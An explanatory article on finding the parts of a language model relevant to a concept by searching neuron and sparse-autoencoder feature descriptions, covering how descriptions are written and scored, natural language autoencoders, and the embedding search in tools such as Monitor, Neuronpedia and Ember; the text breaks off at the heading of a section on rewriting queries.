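# Searching neuron and feature descriptions to find the parts of a language model that matter for a concept

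## Neurons, features and three meanings of "relevant to a concept"

Description search is a way to find the parts of a language model that relate to a chosen topic. A language model is made up of a very large number of small numerical components. For some models, research groups have published databases that give a short plain-English description of each component, such as "references to biblical texts and verses". A user types a topic, and the search compares it with the descriptions and returns a list of components. The user can then look at the texts those components respond to, or strengthen the components or switch them off and see how the model's answers change.

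Suppose a user types "bible verses" into the database that the research lab Transluce built for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The search can return hundreds of components. Transluce switched off a set of this kind to see whether doing so changed how the model compares 9.8 with 9.11. Whether these are the components that matter for Bible verses depends on what "matter" means. There are at least three reasonable definitions, and a list of components can do well on one of them and badly on the others.

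### Neurons and their activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer revises. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP expands the token's list to 14,336 numbers and then compresses it again. A *neuron* is one of those 14,336 positions, and its *activation* is the number at that position for a particular token.

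Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, the write-up of Transluce's database, give the formula for neuron *i*:

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

Here z is the token's list of numbers as it enters the MLP, and w₁ and w₂ are two lists of the neuron's weights, learned in training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works roughly like a gate. When it is open, the second factor determines the sign, so a neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some tokens and strongly negative on others.

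A neuron's activation often means something different depending on its sign, or *polarity*. One neuron in the database is strongly positive on text about the eastern Sierra and East Coast breweries, and strongly negative on text about Portland and Puget Sound. Choi and colleagues therefore describe each polarity separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each such neuron as two detectors, because its positive and negative activations respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input.

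Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 MLP neurons, or 917,504 polarities. Examining each polarity for one minute, eight hours a day, would take about 1,900 working days. A neuron's address doesn't indicate what it responds to. For example, the positive activations of layer 31, neuron 8883 respond to the letters "ab" in words like "stab" and "LAB". People therefore search a database of descriptions, which a language model writes after looking at each neuron's *exemplars*, the excerpts on which the neuron is most active. Neuronpedia, an open platform for looking inside language models, offers search over more than 50 million components, and in November 2026 it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

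### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

One short description per neuron is often too little, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The mixture is not always obvious. Earlier work had labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, as possibly having a single meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that sorts 1,000 strongly activating excerpts per neuron into five groups and describes each group separately. For this neuron, the groups included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. A search for one of these could easily miss the neuron if its only description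 mentions another.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several neurons that it also uses for others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class this as a hypothesis. It is probably not the whole story, because mixed neurons can pay off without it. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation. Imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token:

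- If the neuron is on for situation A only, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7.

The mixed neuron predicts better, so training favours it.

The amount of mixing depends on how strongly a neuron is activated. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge could tell one neuron's activating texts from another's. At their strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the components of a transcoder, a learned substitute for the MLP whose components researchers had expected to show much less mixing. Over a wider range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably. This matters for search because Choi and colleagues took their exemplars from the very top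 of the range, so a description can be right about a neuron's strongest activations but miss the rest of what it does.

### Features of a sparse autoencoder

The main alternative is to stop describing neurons and describe something cleaner. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each list of activations x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

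x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the numbers in x, and b is a constant offset. Each f is the strength of that direction on the current token. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction. It also penalises the total size of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. An *SAE feature* is one of these directions, and f is its activation. In this standard design f is never negative, so a feature has only one polarity to describe. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features.

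Features tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but neurons are still worth searching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of the behaviour. The account based on SAE features was roughly as compact. Databases now hold both neurons and features, and the word *unit* covers either, since it means anything that has an activation and a description.

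Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal influence on how the model expresses it. An SAE feature can be listed in a database without having been shown to meet either condition.

### Three meanings of relevance

A unit can be relevant to a concept *by description*, when the text attached to it names the concept. This kind of relevance can change when a different person or model writes the description, even though the unit stays the same. For example, Neuronpedia lists an SAE feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two automatic descriptions from two different language models. One is "the", and the other describes Christian doctrinal terms, with references to the Bible, Scripture and God. A search for "bible verses" would probably find this feature through the second description but not the first.

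A unit is relevant to a concept *by activation* if it is active when the concept is present in the text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict version, in which the neuron must be active on all texts that fit the description and on no others. Without the second condition, a unit that was active on every token would count as relevant to Bible verses. In practice activity is a matter of degree, so the tester has to choose a threshold and a set of texts to compare against.

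A unit can also be relevant *by effect*, meaning that changing it changes what the model does with the concept. Huang and colleagues test this separately. For a neuron whose description is about years, they give the model the prompt "The year after Y is", replace the neuron's activation with its activation from a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match.

Activity in a unit does not imply that the unit has an effect, because a model can hold information in a unit without relying on that unit. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking the 768 coordinates of a word's representation in a multilingual model, for grammatical properties such as number and gender. The ranking that best identified the coordinates the model used was not the best for a separate classifier predicting the property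 from the top-ranked coordinates. The information the classifier could read overlapped only partly with the information the model used.

### Clamping, steering and attribution

Testing for an effect means interfering with the model as it runs, or at least estimating what interference would do.

*Clamping* fixes a unit's activation at a chosen value, whatever the text. Clamping to zero switches the unit off.

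*Steering* changes the model's output by strengthening or weakening chosen units or directions. For example, *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds an SAE feature's direction to the model's internal state at every token, scaled to plus or minus twice the feature's highest recorded activation.

*Attribution* estimates how much a unit contributes to a particular output without changing the unit. In its simplest form, it is the activation multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly. A neuron with activation 3 and gradient 0.5 gets an attribution of 1.5. The method Arora and colleagues use scores every neuron in a single backward pass through the model, so it takes little compute. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) points out that a high attribution does not show which concept the neuron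 represents.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes between switching a feature off, which tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and strengthening it, which tests whether it is sufficient. If the behaviour disappears when the feature is off, the model needed that feature under the conditions of the test. If strengthening the feature produces the behaviour, the feature can be enough to cause it, though the model might never produce the behaviour that way by itself.

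### One unit, two queries

A neuron can be relevant to a concept in one of the three senses but not in another. Suppose a neuron is active wherever a colon separates two numbers. The twenty excerpts that activate it most strongly all happen to be citations like "John 3:16", so its description is "Bible verses". It is also active, a little less strongly, on "the train leaves at 9:30". If we clamp the neuron to zero, the model recites and identifies scripture as well as before, because other units supply the necessary information, but it starts to get questions like "what time is 45 minutes after 9:30?" wrong.

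| Query | By description | By activation | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible verses | yes | yes, if the text cites chapter and verse | no |
| clock times | no | yes | yes |

A search for "bible verses" returns this neuron, even though switching it off doesn't change how the model handles them. The neuron does affect how the model handles clock times, but a search for "clock times" misses it. It would fail Huang and colleagues' strict test of activation for both concepts, because the test requires a neuron to be active on one concept alone and this one is active on both.

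Real units can have the same gap between activity and effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that is strongly active on the word "primary". Strengthening this feature does not make the model write about primary things in any useful sense, and strengthening it enough makes the model repeat "school".

### Precision and recall

*Precision* and *recall* measure how good a search result is. Precision is the share of the retrieved units that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant units that the search retrieved. If a search returns 10 units, 6 of them are relevant, and the database holds 20 relevant units in all, then precision is 6/10 = 0.6 and recall is 6/20 = 0.3.

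Increasing recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. If 20 of the 917,504 polarities in Transluce's database are relevant, returning every polarity would give a recall of 1 but a precision of about 0.00002.

Both numbers also depend on the meaning of "relevant". Take the same 10 retrieved units and judge them in each of the three ways, again with invented counts:

| Meaning of "relevant" | Relevant among the 10 | Relevant in the database | Precision | Recall |
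|---|---|---|---|---|
| By description | 9 | 15 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| By activation | 6 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| By effect | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The search is the same in every row. A precision of 0.9 would be a good result for someone who wanted matching descriptions, but quite misleading for someone about to switch the units off. Huang and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" differently, counting texts for a single neuron. Their precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the neuron, and their recall is the share of texts activating the neuron that fit the description.

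Precision is easier to measure than recall, because it only requires checking the units the search returned, while recall also requires knowing which of the other units are relevant. Measuring recall by activation is manageable, since one can run the model on texts with and without the concept and record every unit's activation. Measuring it by effect is much harder, because units can work in groups, and switching off one member may change nothing if the others compensate. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding such groups exactly would require testing every combination. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion possible pairs of neurons alone, so any figure for recall by effect has to rest on samples or on estimates such as attribution.

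## How the searchable descriptions are written and scored

If a unit's description is vague or wrong, better matching between queries and descriptions won't help.

The usual way of writing descriptions comes from Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They showed GPT-4 text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron of GPT-2 XL and asked for a short explanation. To test the explanation, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some text, then compared the predictions with the real values. Most explanations scored poorly. The average was 0.151 out of 1, and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, according to Feldhus and Kopf's (2025) survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Transluce's pipeline follows the same outline but changes nearly every step.

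### Collecting excerpts and proposing descriptions

Choi and colleagues cut a large set of chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text into excerpts of at most 95 tokens. Each excerpt includes a fixed 30-token chat opening, which leaves about 65 tokens of context per excerpt for describing a neuron. They split the excerpts into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing between them and one for a final check.

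The exemplars for each polarity of each neuron are the top excerpts when ranked by the neuron's single strongest activation in each excerpt. An excerpt with a single sharp spike therefore ranks above one on which the neuron is moderately active throughout.

An *explainer* model, GPT-4o-mini, then read 10 to 20 exemplars and proposed a description. Bills and colleagues had listed each token next to its activation, which breaks up the text. Choi and colleagues left the text whole and put double braces around the most active tokens, and the descriptions scored higher. Scores fell when the prompt included more worked examples or asked the explainer to reason step by step first. Choi and colleagues suspect both changes made the proposals less varied.

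Variety matters because the method samples many descriptions and keeps the best one. These are four of the proposals for the neuron that responds to the letters "ab", with their scores:

| Proposed description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" | 0.86 |
| certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| mentions of stability or reliability | 0.08 |
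| technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The third proposal probably comes from exemplars containing the word "stable". If it had ended up in the database, a search for "stability" would return a neuron that responds to spelling.

### The simulation score

The scores in the table come from a *simulator*, a model that receives a description and an excerpt and predicts the unit's activation on each token, from 0 to 10. The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

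r = Σ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σ (sₜ − s̄)² × Σ (aₜ − ā)² )

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The sums run over all tokens of all the test excerpts together. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means the predictions are no use.

Take the invented neuron from the previous section, which is active wherever a colon separates two numbers but has the description "Bible verses". Suppose the test texts are a citation and a few random words:

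| Token | John | 3 | : | 16 | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "Bible verses" | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 2 and 3. The numerator is 100 and the two sums of squares are 104 and 112, so the wrong description gets an excellent score of r = 100 / √(104 × 112) ≈ 0.93. If we add the four tokens "at 9:30", with real activations of 0, 0, 4 and 8, the simulator predicts 0 for all four because nothing there suggests a Bible verse. The score for the same description then drops to about 0.64 because the test texts changed.

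Bills and colleagues used a general-purpose model with a long prompt as the simulator. That would have been too slow for scoring many candidate descriptions for every neuron in Llama, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead. A simulator should learn from accurate descriptions, but paying people to write thousands of them is expensive. Choi and colleagues therefore trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to pick the best candidate for each of 2,000 new neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

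### Keeping the best of 25

The average score of the best description rises quickly with the first few proposals and then levels off, following a power law. To get good descriptions from fewer samples, Choi and colleagues *distilled* the explainer. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each polarity of 2,000 neurons, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce similar descriptions on the first try. The untuned model would need about 150 samples to match the tuned one with 50.

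The tuned model then wrote 25 descriptions for every polarity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the database keeps the best one from each set. Choi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer that scored slightly higher, but they used the GPT-4o-mini version's descriptions for the database because they could run it faster.

The whole job cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. Running the simulator to score every candidate took only a quarter of that. Scoring can cost more than writing the descriptions, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 on writing descriptions for 540 SAE features with another pipeline, and $45 on scoring them.

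### How good the descriptions are

Choi and colleagues compared their descriptions with a human expert's on 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert, one of the paper's authors, saw the same exemplars and could try out descriptions on the simulator before settling on one. The automatic descriptions had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the expert's, and scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

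This comparison may overstate the machine's advantage. The machine had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three and spent under four minutes. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions in much the same style. To check whether this training affected the result, Choi and colleagues rescored everything with a larger Llama model they had not fine-tuned. The machine's descriptions still scored higher, but only by 0.38 to 0.34.

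The automatic descriptions are probably about as good as those of an expert working quickly. The absolute scores mean much less because they depend on the simulator. The same descriptions score 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so scores can't be compared between databases that used different simulators.

Description quality also varies within the database. The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11, then rises. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores form two clusters, one for neurons with fairly good descriptions and one for neurons with much worse ones.

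### What the score rewards

The simulator's test for each polarity uses 25 excerpts: the 20 on which the neuron is most active in the second part of the data, and 5 random ones. The random excerpts penalise descriptions that are too broad. A description like "English words" would lead the simulator to predict activity everywhere, and that prediction would be wrong on the random excerpts.

A score based on five random excerpts will rarely show that a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to chapter-and-verse citations and its description is "religious text". The score would reveal the problem only if the excerpts happened to include a prayer or a sermon on which the neuron is inactive, and they almost never will. After trying their own search interface, Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score that tests related texts where the neuron is inactive.

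The test also provides little information about weaker activations. This matters in practice because Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a neuron with a high attribution for some behaviour was active below the range its description covers. Both gaps lead to search errors, since a search returns irrelevant units when descriptions are too broad and misses relevant ones when they are too narrow.

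Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how much the choice of exemplars affects descriptions of SAE features. One feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B is active on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". An explainer given only the most strongly activating excerpts described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. An explainer given randomly chosen activating excerpts also mentioned the television series and "buff" in the sense of an enthusiast. A judge then used each description to tell activating from non-activating texts, across all levels of activation. It was right 74% of the time with the narrow description and 93% with the broad one.

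Random sampling doesn't always produce the better description. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explainer given random excerpts wrote a description about prepositions and possession. That description scored 54%, barely better than guessing, while the one based on the strongest excerpts scored 89%. Across more than 500 features, however, sampling from all levels of activation scored slightly better on this test than using the strongest excerpts, with a median of 74% against 72%.

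Feldhus and Kopf object that the simulator is itself an opaque language model, so a high score could reflect its skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description. Fine-tuning the simulator could make this worse. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might learn links between wording and activations that a human reader would never make, and so give higher scores to descriptions that people find less clear.

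### Other ways to score a description

Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a way to sort texts into two piles, those that activate the unit and those that don't. This is closer to what a search user needs than predicting exact activations. They propose four scores of this kind:

- In *detection*, a language model reads the description and several texts, and picks out those that should activate the unit.
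- In *fuzzing*, the texts come with some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones.
- In *surprisal* scoring, the description should make activating texts easier for a language model to predict, compared with a generic description such as "various unrelated sentences".
- In *embedding* scoring, the description acts as a search query and the texts as documents.

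Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and each text into vectors, then rates each text's relevance by the cosine similarity between its vector and the description's (how closely the two vectors point the same way). The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance. For the description "American football positions", a sentence about a tight end should get a higher rating than a sentence about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

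This method uses a description to find texts, the reverse of a search in which a user's query finds descriptions. It takes very little compute, so it can test descriptions on many more excerpts. But it favours descriptions that resemble their texts in topic. Descriptions written from only the strongest excerpts scored slightly higher than those written from a wider sample (a median of 0.70 against 0.68), whereas the wider sample did better on detection.

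The scores don't agree very well. Across 600 features, the rank correlation with the simulation score was 0.70 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.33 for embedding scoring and 0.20 for surprisal. A database that kept the best-scoring description of each feature would often keep a different one if it used a different score.

Descriptions of neurons scored much worse on detection than descriptions of SAE features. For Llama-3.1-8B, the median score for features was 0.83. For neurons it was 0.53, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token, and a randomly assigned description gets 0.51. Transluce's score of 0.61 is not directly comparable with the 0.53, because Paulo and colleagues drew their texts evenly from all levels of activation, while most of Transluce's came from the very top, where neurons are easiest to describe.

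Detection also has a weakness, which is that the non-activating texts are usually easy to rule out. Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random non-activating text usually has nothing in common with the activating ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest using texts that activate similar features as harder counterexamples.

All of these scores concern what activates a unit. *Intervention scoring* looks at what the unit does to the output. Paulo and colleagues strengthen a feature while the model writes, and then ask whether the description fits the resulting text better than it fits the model's ordinary text:

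S = average of log p(description | text written with the change) − average of log p(description | ordinary text)

A separate language model reads the passage and estimates p, the probability that the description names something the passage has an "amplified amount" of. If the description is ten times as likely after the altered texts as after the ordinary ones, S is ln 10, or about 2.3. A large enough change to any feature could make the model repeat the same word over and over, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only changes that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

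With this score, they could interpret many features that do poorly on the others. For example, one feature makes the model write words about reputation, though no simple description covers the texts that activate it. The explainer based its descriptions for this test on which tokens became more likely when the feature was strengthened. Most searchable databases rely on activating excerpts instead, and can miss a feature's effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a Llama neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password cracker John the Ripper, but its Transluce description doesn't mention the name.

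### What the databases hold in 2026

Transluce's database covers one model, and the tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote most of its descriptions. Neuronpedia is much more mixed. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, it started in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, and in one early experiment volunteers wrote explanations and language models scored them. In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million community explanations.

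Language models wrote most of the other descriptions. Paulo and colleagues produced the descriptions they contributed for Gemma and Llama features with an open pipeline they had tuned for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced new descriptions for many Gemma 2 features, with a prompt designed for models that reason before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single search can therefore compare descriptions that are worded in quite different ways.

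The choice of explainer may matter less than expected. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, descriptions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 70-billion-parameter Llama and a human all had median detection scores of 0.74 or 0.75, while those written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a median of 0.70. But those models are two years old, and the researchers had not tuned their prompt for Claude.

Some units have no description. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues made more than 64 million units from ten Gemma 3 models available to browse before the descriptions for some models were finished (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). Other units never activate on the sampled text, so an explainer has no examples to describe. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features in its larger autoencoders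 were never active.

The newest large collection took more work per neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI research agents run experiments on neurons of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them. The results are in a public "neuron atlas". Using a neuron's description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage. The test used random text for comparison, which made it easier, so this figure doesn't show how accurate the judge would be on closely related passages.

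Two of their other tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. In the other, they used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

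### Descriptions from natural language autoencoders

Since May 2026, Neuronpedia has also offered descriptions that involve no exemplars. They come from *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector h, the model's whole list of numbers for one token, and writes a text z about it. The *reconstructor* receives only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average squared error,

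‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

so the verbaliser gets a reward for texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector.

This formula doesn't require z to be readable, or even true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encourage readable text by first training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each token. At that stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training they explain 60–80%. On this scale, 0% means doing no better than always guessing the average vector.

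The verbaliser normally describes a whole activation vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave it the direction of one SAE feature instead, and it sometimes produced a sensible description that agreed with the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. This is cheaper than asking a frontier model for a description, and nobody has to decide which excerpts to show or how to word the prompt. But Lin and Chanin call their experiment very unscientific and don't know why it works when it does.

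They also tried using NLAs to score existing descriptions. Turning a description into a vector with the reconstructor and comparing it with the feature's direction gave bad scores almost every time. Comparing the wording of the description with the verbaliser's text worked better. But this only measures whether the two descriptions agree, so a description could score well because both contain the same mistake.

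The verbaliser tends to invent details, which is a particular problem for search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it usually gets the general theme right but can get the specifics wrong. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, it might name a king whom the passage never mentions. If the same happened in a feature's description, a search for that king would return the feature.

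Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, the verbaliser's texts become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. Chen instead trained the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a text, which kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

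A good reconstruction is weak evidence for a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Chalnev, who independently built a similar system. Its texts were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were better than the system at identifying what the activations contained. Chalnev took the 95.7% mostly as a sign that the two models had adapted to each other.

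## How a query is matched to descriptions

Once every unit has a description, finding the units for a concept is an ordinary text search. The search compares the user's query only with the descriptions, without running the language model or examining activations. It can therefore cover millions of units quickly, but it can't detect wrong descriptions.

### Keyword and pattern search

The simplest method returns every description that contains the words in the query. A search for "bible" finds "quotations from the Bible" but misses "passages of scripture". It also finds "the Bible Belt in US politics", which has little to do with the text of the Bible. If the search matches parts of words, a query for "cat" also finds "category" and "education".

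In *pattern search*, the user writes a regular expression, a short formula for a set of strings. For example, `\b(bible|biblical|scriptures?)\b` matches "bible", "biblical", "scripture" and "scriptures", but only as whole words. This solves the problem with "cat" and lets the user list synonyms, but the user still has to guess the wording. In Transluce's database, each description is the best-scoring of 25 proposals, and the score doesn't favour the words a user is likely to type.

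Both methods are still useful for names and exact strings. They are also easy to check, because the user can see why each description matched. If no description matches, they return an empty list.

### Embedding search

Embedding search handles synonyms by comparing meanings instead of spellings. As in embedding scoring, an embedding model gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The search has four steps:

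1. Turn every description into a vector and store the vectors. This only has to happen once.
2. Turn the query into a vector with the same embedding model.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the query's vector and each stored vector.
4. Sort the units by similarity and keep the top k.

For a query vector q and a description vector d, the cosine similarity is

cos(q, d) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / ( √Σ qᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ² )

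Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it. If all the vectors have length 1, the denominator is also 1, and comparing a query with the whole database takes a single matrix multiplication.

Suppose the query is "bible verses" and the database holds five descriptions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which individually have no obvious meaning. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses three numbers, which stand for religion, quoted passages, and politics or trade. The query's vector is (4, 3, 0), which has a length of 5.

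| Description | Vector | Cosine similarity | Contains "bible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| quotations from the Bible | (1, 1, 0) | 0.99 | yes |
| verses of the Quran | (2, 1, 0) | 0.98 | no |
| passages of scripture, such as John 3:16 | (2, 2, 1) | 0.93 | no |
| the Bible Belt in US politics | (1, 0, 1) | 0.57 | yes |
| prices of used cars | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | no |

For the Quran, the calculation is (4 × 2 + 3 × 1) / (5 × √5) = 11 / 11.18 ≈ 0.98.

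The first and third of these descriptions refer to the concept. A keyword search for "bible" finds the first but misses the third, and it also returns the Bible Belt description, so its precision and recall are both 0.5. An embedding search with k = 3 finds both, along with the Quran description. With k = 2, it misses the scripture passages description because the Quran description ranks higher, so precision and recall are again 0.5.

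The Quran ranks high because it is a closely related subject. Cosine similarity measures how much two texts have in common, not whether a unit with this description would respond to the concept. Changing k can't remove the error, because the Quran ranks above the scripture passages, so any k large enough to include those passages also includes the Quran.

A search also can't separate units whose descriptions are nearly identical. *SAEExplainer* (2026) proposes a measure of how often this happens to SAE features that are quite different. It compares every pair of features by their learned directions and by the embeddings of their descriptions. It then takes the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions and calculates what share of them have descriptions among the most similar 10% of all pairs. A lower share is better, and it would be about 10% if the descriptions were unrelated to the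 directions. The descriptions can be correct even when the share is high, since two features with very different directions could both respond to scripture. But the search will still give such features almost the same score, and small differences in wording will decide which comes first.

### The search functions of Monitor, Neuronpedia and Goodfire

Researchers embedded neuron descriptions before public search tools for them existed. OpenAI embedded each neuron's explanation to cluster the explanations, according to Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a blog post on the 2023 work by Bills and colleagues.

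*Monitor* is Transluce's interface for observing and steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Transluce (2024) published the code for Monitor and for writing the descriptions. Monitor embeds text with text-embedding-3-large, a commercial model from OpenAI. By default, it selects the 500 best-matching neurons when the user wants to weaken a concept and the 50 best when the user wants to strengthen one.

The two defaults probably differ because suppressing a concept takes more neurons than bringing it out. Suppression has to reach most of the neurons that carry the concept, since the rest may compensate. Strengthening a few neurons can be enough to bring a concept out, and strengthening hundreds at once could make the output incoherent. Both defaults stay the same whatever the concept is. Monitor takes 500 neurons for "the Book of Habakkuk", just as it does for "religion", although the database probably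 contains far fewer than 500 that concern Habakkuk.

Neuronpedia calls its version "Search Explanations" to distinguish it from tools that run a text of the user's choice through the model and list the most active units (described in Lin, 2025, *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*). In an example from Neuronpedia's setup instructions (2023), a search for "cat" also returns "feline", "tabby" and "animal". The search finds the synonym "feline", which a keyword search would miss, but it also returns the broader category "animal", and a unit that responds to animals in general may not be what the user wants.

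Neuronpedia also uses text-embedding-3-large, but with vectors of 256 numbers instead of the 3,072 the model can produce. For a database of 50 million units, at four bytes per number, the shorter vectors take about 51 gigabytes and the longer ones would take about 614. The shorter vectors keep less detail, so they may blur some fine distinctions between descriptions.

Because Monitor and Neuronpedia use the same embedding model, they can make the same mistakes about which phrases are similar. If both return units with similar descriptions, the second result adds little evidence that the wording fits the query. Both also depend on OpenAI's service. Someone who runs their own copy of Neuronpedia without an OpenAI key gets no results from this search. If OpenAI withdrew the model, Neuronpedia would have to embed all its descriptions again, because vectors from different embedding models aren't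 comparable.

In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a programming interface that let programmers inspect and change SAE features in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to Ember's documentation, its search() function compares a query such as "formal writing style" with the features' labels, Goodfire's word for descriptions. It returns 10 features by default.

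Because search() returns the features as objects in a program, the programmer can pass them to the next step, such as strengthening them, without reading their exemplars. Goodfire's *Quickstart* also covers Auto Steer, which takes a description of the behaviour the user wants and chooses both the features and how much to change each one. This is convenient, but it removes the step where a person might notice a bad match. Goodfire also offered functions that compare two sets of conversations or reorder an existing list of features.

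Goodfire may no longer offer search() to the public. In 2026, Goodfire invited readers of *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* to get in touch for access to Silico, a newer platform. Neuronpedia's search was still open to everyone in autumn 2026.

### Rewriting the query

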